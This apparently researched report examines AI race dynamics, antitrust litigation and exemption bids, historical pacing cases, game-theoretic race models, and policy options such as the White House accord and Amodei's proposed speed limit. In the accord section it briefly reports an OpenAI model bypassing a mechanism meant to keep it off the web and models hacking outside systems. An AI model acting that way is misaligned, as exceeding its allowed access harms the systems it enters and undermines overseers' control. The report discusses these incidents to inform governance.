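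The complaint also uses the companies' legal caution against them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as evidence that they meant to go ahead anyway. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have less reason to raise legal doubts in public.

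*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps the plaintiffs. A cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking for the same restrictions, and each letter named all eight as recipients. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the request with each other. The Supreme Court held that knowing the plan called for joint action and then taking part in it was enough for an unlawful conspiracy.

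But the distributors in that case accepted definite terms, including minimum ticket prices, and changed their contracts to match. Amodei's essay did not specify a speed, and companies can agree with an opinion without agreeing to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted only one step, admitting evaluators, and it does not require either to produce less. The companies' private discussions could matter more. The complaint alleges that a working group of their representatives had met regularly since July, and if the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand the group's records.

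The plaintiffs also have to show that they suffered a loss. They argue that a subscriber who pays the same price for a product that improves more slowly has in effect overpaid. Suppose a $20 subscription would have been worth $21 a month if the companies had competed fully. Each subscriber would lose $12 a year, and 10 million subscribers could claim $360 million after damages are tripled. To prove the $1 difference, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to measure how much rivalry speeds up AI. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that any slowdown has not yet reached the products on sale, and Anthropic's release of a record-setting model in November made a loss harder to show.

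No court has ruled on any of this. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reported on 3 October that the companies had until 14 or 15 October to respond. The first case conference is scheduled for 23 December before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

### The request for an exemption

The companies have also asked for protection from such lawsuits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for safety conversations. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from newcomers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both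 more regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves.

Critics on the left and the right share this suspicion. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), from the conservative Patriot Post, accuses the companies of wanting to suspend the law so they can form a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous. But it points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

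The critics have a good argument from economic theory. In the earlier patent-race example, which involved no danger, two laboratories expected a joint profit of 61 when they raced and 73 when they agreed to go slowly. Companies would therefore want such an agreement whether or not they were worried about safety, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that the public needs one. They may still be sincere, since a slowdown could be both profitable and necessary.

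Asking for both regulation and an exemption is less contradictory than Ferguson suggests, because a law could take years to pass and an exemption could apply until then. But under a law, legislators would decide how fast is too fast. Under a broad exemption the companies would decide, and they would have little reason to consider what customers lose by waiting.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed competition experts from across the political spectrum in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most also opposed a formal exemption for safety agreements between AI companies, but saw value in guidance from regulators. One, citing the engineers' case, thought the law should forbid regulators from accepting less competition in exchange for other benefits. Another would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted the experts without naming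 them and gave no count, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that block competitors. In 1980, for example, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the American electrical code and vote against allowing plastic pipes. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued one of the steel companies, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages, which were then tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988.

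Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. A favorable letter would reassure companies about the federal government, but it would not stop state governments or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. Companies also lack general guidance, because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. Felstead reports that the agencies have since opened an inquiry into the subject. Felstead wants new guidelines that specify when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason, and opposes giving AI companies a general exemption from competition law.

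### Carmakers and clean exhaust

In the 1950s American carmakers began working together on smog, which was making the air in Los Angeles hard to breathe. They presented this as a public service. In 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging each other.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of using their cooperation on pollution controls to delay the technology, partly by agreeing that none would install a device before the others. In early 1964 the carmakers had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. By August the carmakers had found that they could meet the earlier date. They settled the case later in 1969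 without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed not to restrain competition in pollution controls and to license their shared patents to anyone for free.

Sharing patents may help spread safety technology, but if every company gets an invention free and all introduce it on the same day, no company gains by inventing it first. Car companies already had little reason to hurry to develop cleaner exhaust, because it mostly benefited people other than the car's buyer.

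The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about German carmakers in July 2021. It found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, including its Audi and Porsche brands, had colluded from 2009 to 2014 over a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills, so each knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel.

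This was the Commission's first cartel decision against companies that had only held back technical development, and had not fixed prices or divided up customers. AI companies that agreed to slow down could therefore face a case in Europe even if Congress exempted them from US antitrust law. But the Commission did not object to everything the carmakers had done together. For example, it told them that their work on common quality standards for AdBlue was allowed.

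In both cases the companies held back a technology that protected the public and went on selling the product that caused the harm. An agreement to pace AI is meant to slow the potentially harmful product while work on safeguards continues. Safety and capability are hard to separate in practice, because a more capable model may also be better at finding security flaws or following instructions. The carmakers' history suggests that a pacing agreement should exempt safety research, so that companies still gain from being first with a better safeguard. Independent suppliers exposed the American carmakers' delay, and a pacing agreement would be easier to trust if outsiders could similarly test whether the AI companies needed the time.

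### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments for now.

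The moratorium shows that competitors can stop without a law, since these scientists were racing each other to publish. It was also easier to keep than an AI pause would be, because it lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, and most of the scientists had no product to sell. Many of the Americans depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which made the Asilomar rules a condition of its funding in 1976. The experiments later proved much safer than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed the rules from 1979, so nobody can say whether the pause prevented any harm.

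The rules came under more strain in the late 1970s, when several teams competed to get bacteria to make human insulin, which promised a large market. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, and said they had destroyed the results. A Harvard team took its work to a military laboratory in England for the level of security the rules required for human genes. Genentech, a new company working with scientists at the City of Hope hospital, built the genes from chemicals instead. Synthetic DNA faced lighter restrictions, and Genentech's team won in 1978. The rules had slowed its rivals more, which gave its method an advantage. A limit on one way of building AI could likewise push developers towards another.

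## How governments change the competition between companies

Governments can change how AI companies compete without limiting the speed of development. They influence what the winner gains, what firms lose by moving fast, and how many firms compete. They can also require every firm to follow the same rule. In the models of AI races, a common rule on speed reduces the danger most, but no government had adopted one by December 2026. The US government has bought AI models from competing companies, punished one of them for limiting how the armed forces could use its model, and persuaded six companies to promise better safety checks.

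### The prize, the cost of speed and the number of firms

Gan's model of three racing labs gives a rough idea of how much each kind of action could matter. The second column lists ways a government might bring about each change. Gan did not model these measures individually.

| What changes | Possible means | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
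|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize falls from half to a quarter of the industry's final value | Tax on the winner's profits | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| The prize rises to three quarters | One exclusive state contract | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Each lab bears all the danger it creates | Liability backed by insurance | 3% | 37 | 33% |
| Two labs compete instead of three | Merger | 11% | 28 | 53% |
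| Every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety | Safety requirement | 75% | 16 | 54% |
| Every lab keeps to one slow pace | Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Governments can make winning more valuable by buying from only one company. When several companies can win, each has less reason to hurry to be first. In 2019 the US defence department awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, and the department cancelled the contract in 2021. In 2022 it divided a similar contract, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

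Taxing computing power makes both faster development and safety research more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that divide their spending between performance, which helps them beat rivals, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When the firms in the model are alike, more expensive computing power makes them safer only if performance depends on it more strongly than safety does.

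Suppose a price rise makes every firm buy half as much computing power for both performance and safety. If performance falls by 50% and safety by 29%, the firms have more safety per unit of performance. If those figures are reversed, they have less. It is unclear which case fits AI, because some safety research needs few chips but automated monitoring needs many.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes. With smaller subsidies, supporting a firm that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, but supporting one that is only somewhat more worried, or somewhat more productive, often makes a disaster more likely. A government would therefore need to know how much more careful the firm it supports is than the others, and every company has a reason to exaggerate how careful it is.

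The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports limiting the number of firms and helping those that remain. Because firms can spend the extra money on speed as well as safety, this help works best if it comes with safety conditions. Customers would pay higher prices under this policy, and evidence from the hard disk industry suggests that innovation suffers when fewer than four or five firms remain.

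### The government as a customer

Government orders have helped a young industry advance before. In 1962 the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American companies made, largely for missiles and spacecraft, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and civilian customers bought most of the output. The early orders paid for factories and gave companies experience before civilian demand existed.

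Governments can also use their purchases to promote safety. In 1964 Congress told the agency that buys federal vehicles to set safety standards for them. Carmakers then put many of the required features in ordinary cars before national standards took effect.

Governments can also use their position as customers to press AI companies to loosen restrictions on their models, as the US defence department did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The department had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. It later demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

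On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant to stop enemies from sabotaging military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Defense Department's classified networks, and said the agreement's terms ruled out the same two uses. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

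The department's threat was credible because rivals were willing to supply it. If only Anthropic had been capable, the department would have had to accept Anthropic's terms or do without the technology. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, since its revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year. The supply-chain label was more dangerous because it could also drive away other companies that work for the department.

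The government still worked with Anthropic in some areas. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. When a government is a company's customer, regulator and possible opponent in court, the company has several reasons to keep it content, and not all of them are reasons to be cautious.

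### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

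1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from entering other computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
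4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and the signatories left open whether the four layers should later become law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

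Several of the practices were not new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading laboratories already had internal controls, which sometimes failed. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The board committee addresses a different weakness, which is that executives can ignore safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that received such warnings directly could have overruled the executives.

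Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because labs will gain as much from speeding up as they did before. Audits can still make labs put more effort into safety. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 67.5%, while the share used for research would rise from 50% to 59%. Making the four layers compulsory by law would still leave each lab free to choose its speed. A voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold in the model, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

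The better argument for the accord is that companies cannot agree on how fast to develop AI until they can check how fast their rivals are moving. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on how soon firms learn of a rival's new AI model, and an auditor inside the company could report a new model within weeks. The same auditor could later check how much computing power the company used for training. But although the accord provides for auditors, it doesn't require companies to publish audit results or show them to rivals, so it doesn't give companies the information that would let them trust one another.

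### Who pays the auditor

Auditors may be too lenient with the companies that hire them. Esther Duflo and three co-authors tested this in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

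The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The White House accord calls for an independent auditor but has no comparable system for assigning, paying and checking auditors. Auditing AI is also harder than measuring smoke, because experts disagree about which tests would reveal a dangerous model. A second team of auditors may be unable to tell whether the first was dishonest or used a different test. A law that requires audits without specifying who chooses the auditor could give customers false confidence.

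### A wait before AI builds the next AI

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law based on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
- Government agencies or other outsiders test models and audit companies.
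- Evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as its employees.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people slowing the cycle.
- The law paces the frontier more broadly, so that safety work has time to keep up.

In June, Amodei had already called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

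Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose the next model takes eight months to build, and each model halves the time needed to build its successor. Four models would then take 15 months (8 + 4 + 2 + 1). The table adds a wait before each of the last three models, assuming that all work on the next model stops during each wait.

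| Wait | Months to build all four | Months to build the fourth, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| 14 days | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| 60 days | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 23.9 | 4.0 |

The rule has little effect while models take most of a year to build, but it would matter a great deal if AI research became very fast. The actual delay would be shorter than the required wait, since people and older models could keep working in the meantime. A company might also avoid the rule by making several small improvements, none of which counts as a much stronger model. Evaluators embedded in the company would help enforce the rule because they could see whether a new model was already writing research code, which testers can't tell from the finished product alone.

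Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which it may lengthen. It has also delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei, quoted by Constantin, called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November.

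Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders view a delay of this length.

### Where legislation stands

Congress had not enacted Amodei's five principles by early December 2026, and the main federal measures so far are voluntary or still in draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act. OpenAI's proposal from the same week, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate, which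 is a good reason for the government to do some of the testing itself. In August, the White House and the large AI companies agreed on another voluntary framework.

Some governments already have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to assess and reduce the severe risks of their strongest models. Neither law limits how quickly developers may make their models more capable.

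American politicians disagree about whether a federal law should override state AI laws such as California's. Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Even a company that had passed every audit would then risk having to pay for harm caused by rushing.

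### Capture, newcomers and China

Critics of a federal AI law fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to protect it from competition. The US airline industry is a famous example. Between 1950 and 1974, the board that decided which companies could fly between states received 79 applications from new airlines and approved none. A board that licensed AI developers could also keep new companies out.

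Some parts of Amodei's plan would protect large companies more than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories complained in August that the government was keeping its new voluntary framework private. The European Union's data protection law had the side effect of favoring large companies when it took effect in 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%.

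The speed limit applies to models that advance the frontier, so the leader would have to wait while companies behind it caught up. That makes it a poor way for Anthropic to protect its lead, though a law with a useful speed limit could still contain rules that keep newcomers out. Congress could make those rules less of a barrier by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier, since those models add less danger.

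Chinese companies would be among those catching up during a wait. In August 2026, the American lead over Moonshot was about 135 days of progress, or between one and a half and just over two of the proposed waits. A nine-month lead would cover three or four. The loss would be smaller than these figures suggest, because American work would continue during a wait and Chinese companies learn partly from American models. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills to tighten export controls.

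After a Chinese state visit in September, the White House also announced that the United States and China were working on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which has been the purpose of the hotline between Washington and Moscow since 1963. The AI hotline would not limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's laboratories.

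### A public rival

A government can also compete with the companies by developing AI itself. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one developer convinces them that it puts safety first. A public project could be more convincing than a company because it has no shareholders to satisfy. But it would need AI systems good enough to matter to its rivals, and politicians would have to let it put safety ahead of winning.

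The race to sequence the human genome is a well-known contest between a public project and a company. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and an instrument maker announced a company, soon named Celera, that planned to sequence the genome in three years. Celera intended to sell access to its data, while the public project put new sequences online within a day. Soon after the announcement, the public project moved its deadline earlier.

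| Plan | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| Actual date | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Competition was not the only reason for the change. Much faster sequencing machines became available at about the same time, and Celera's sister company, which made them, sold them to the public project too. But two of the project's leading scientists had proposed a quicker, rougher sequence about four years earlier. Their colleagues did not adopt the idea then but did so within months of Venter's announcement, which suggests that Celera's challenge mattered.

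The public project also accepted lower quality for a time, publishing a draft with around 150,000 gaps. Its scientists then spent almost three more years closing nearly all of them, although the race for public attention was over. Celera had turned to developing drugs by then. A company had little reason to pay for this last stage, because customers would not pay much for a better version of something they could get free.

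Celera was the first to sequence about 1,700 genes, and it could restrict access to their data for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them too. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%, and the gap persisted after the data became free.

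Celera may not have held genetics back overall. Without the company, scientists might have waited longer for all the genes, and Williams did not estimate the value of getting them sooner. The form of the restriction also seems to matter. Sampat and Williams (2019) found that gene patents, which make the patented information public, had little effect on further research.

The public project in this history responded to a private rival by speeding up, which is a concern for AI. The project's leaders depended on Congress for money, and some politicians asked why taxpayers should fund work that a company promised to do sooner. A public AI developer would face the same question whenever a company pulled ahead. It would be more likely to stay cautious if the law set its safety standard and guaranteed several years of funding before the race became close.

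A public AI project would also have to be more selective than the Human Genome Project about what it gave away. Free gene sequences reduced what Celera stood to gain and helped other scientists, with little danger to anyone. Free AI models would also reduce what companies stood to gain, but nobody could withdraw a dangerous model once it was released. The project could avoid that risk by publishing safety methods and keeping its strongest models closed, though this would do less to weaken the companies' reason to race.
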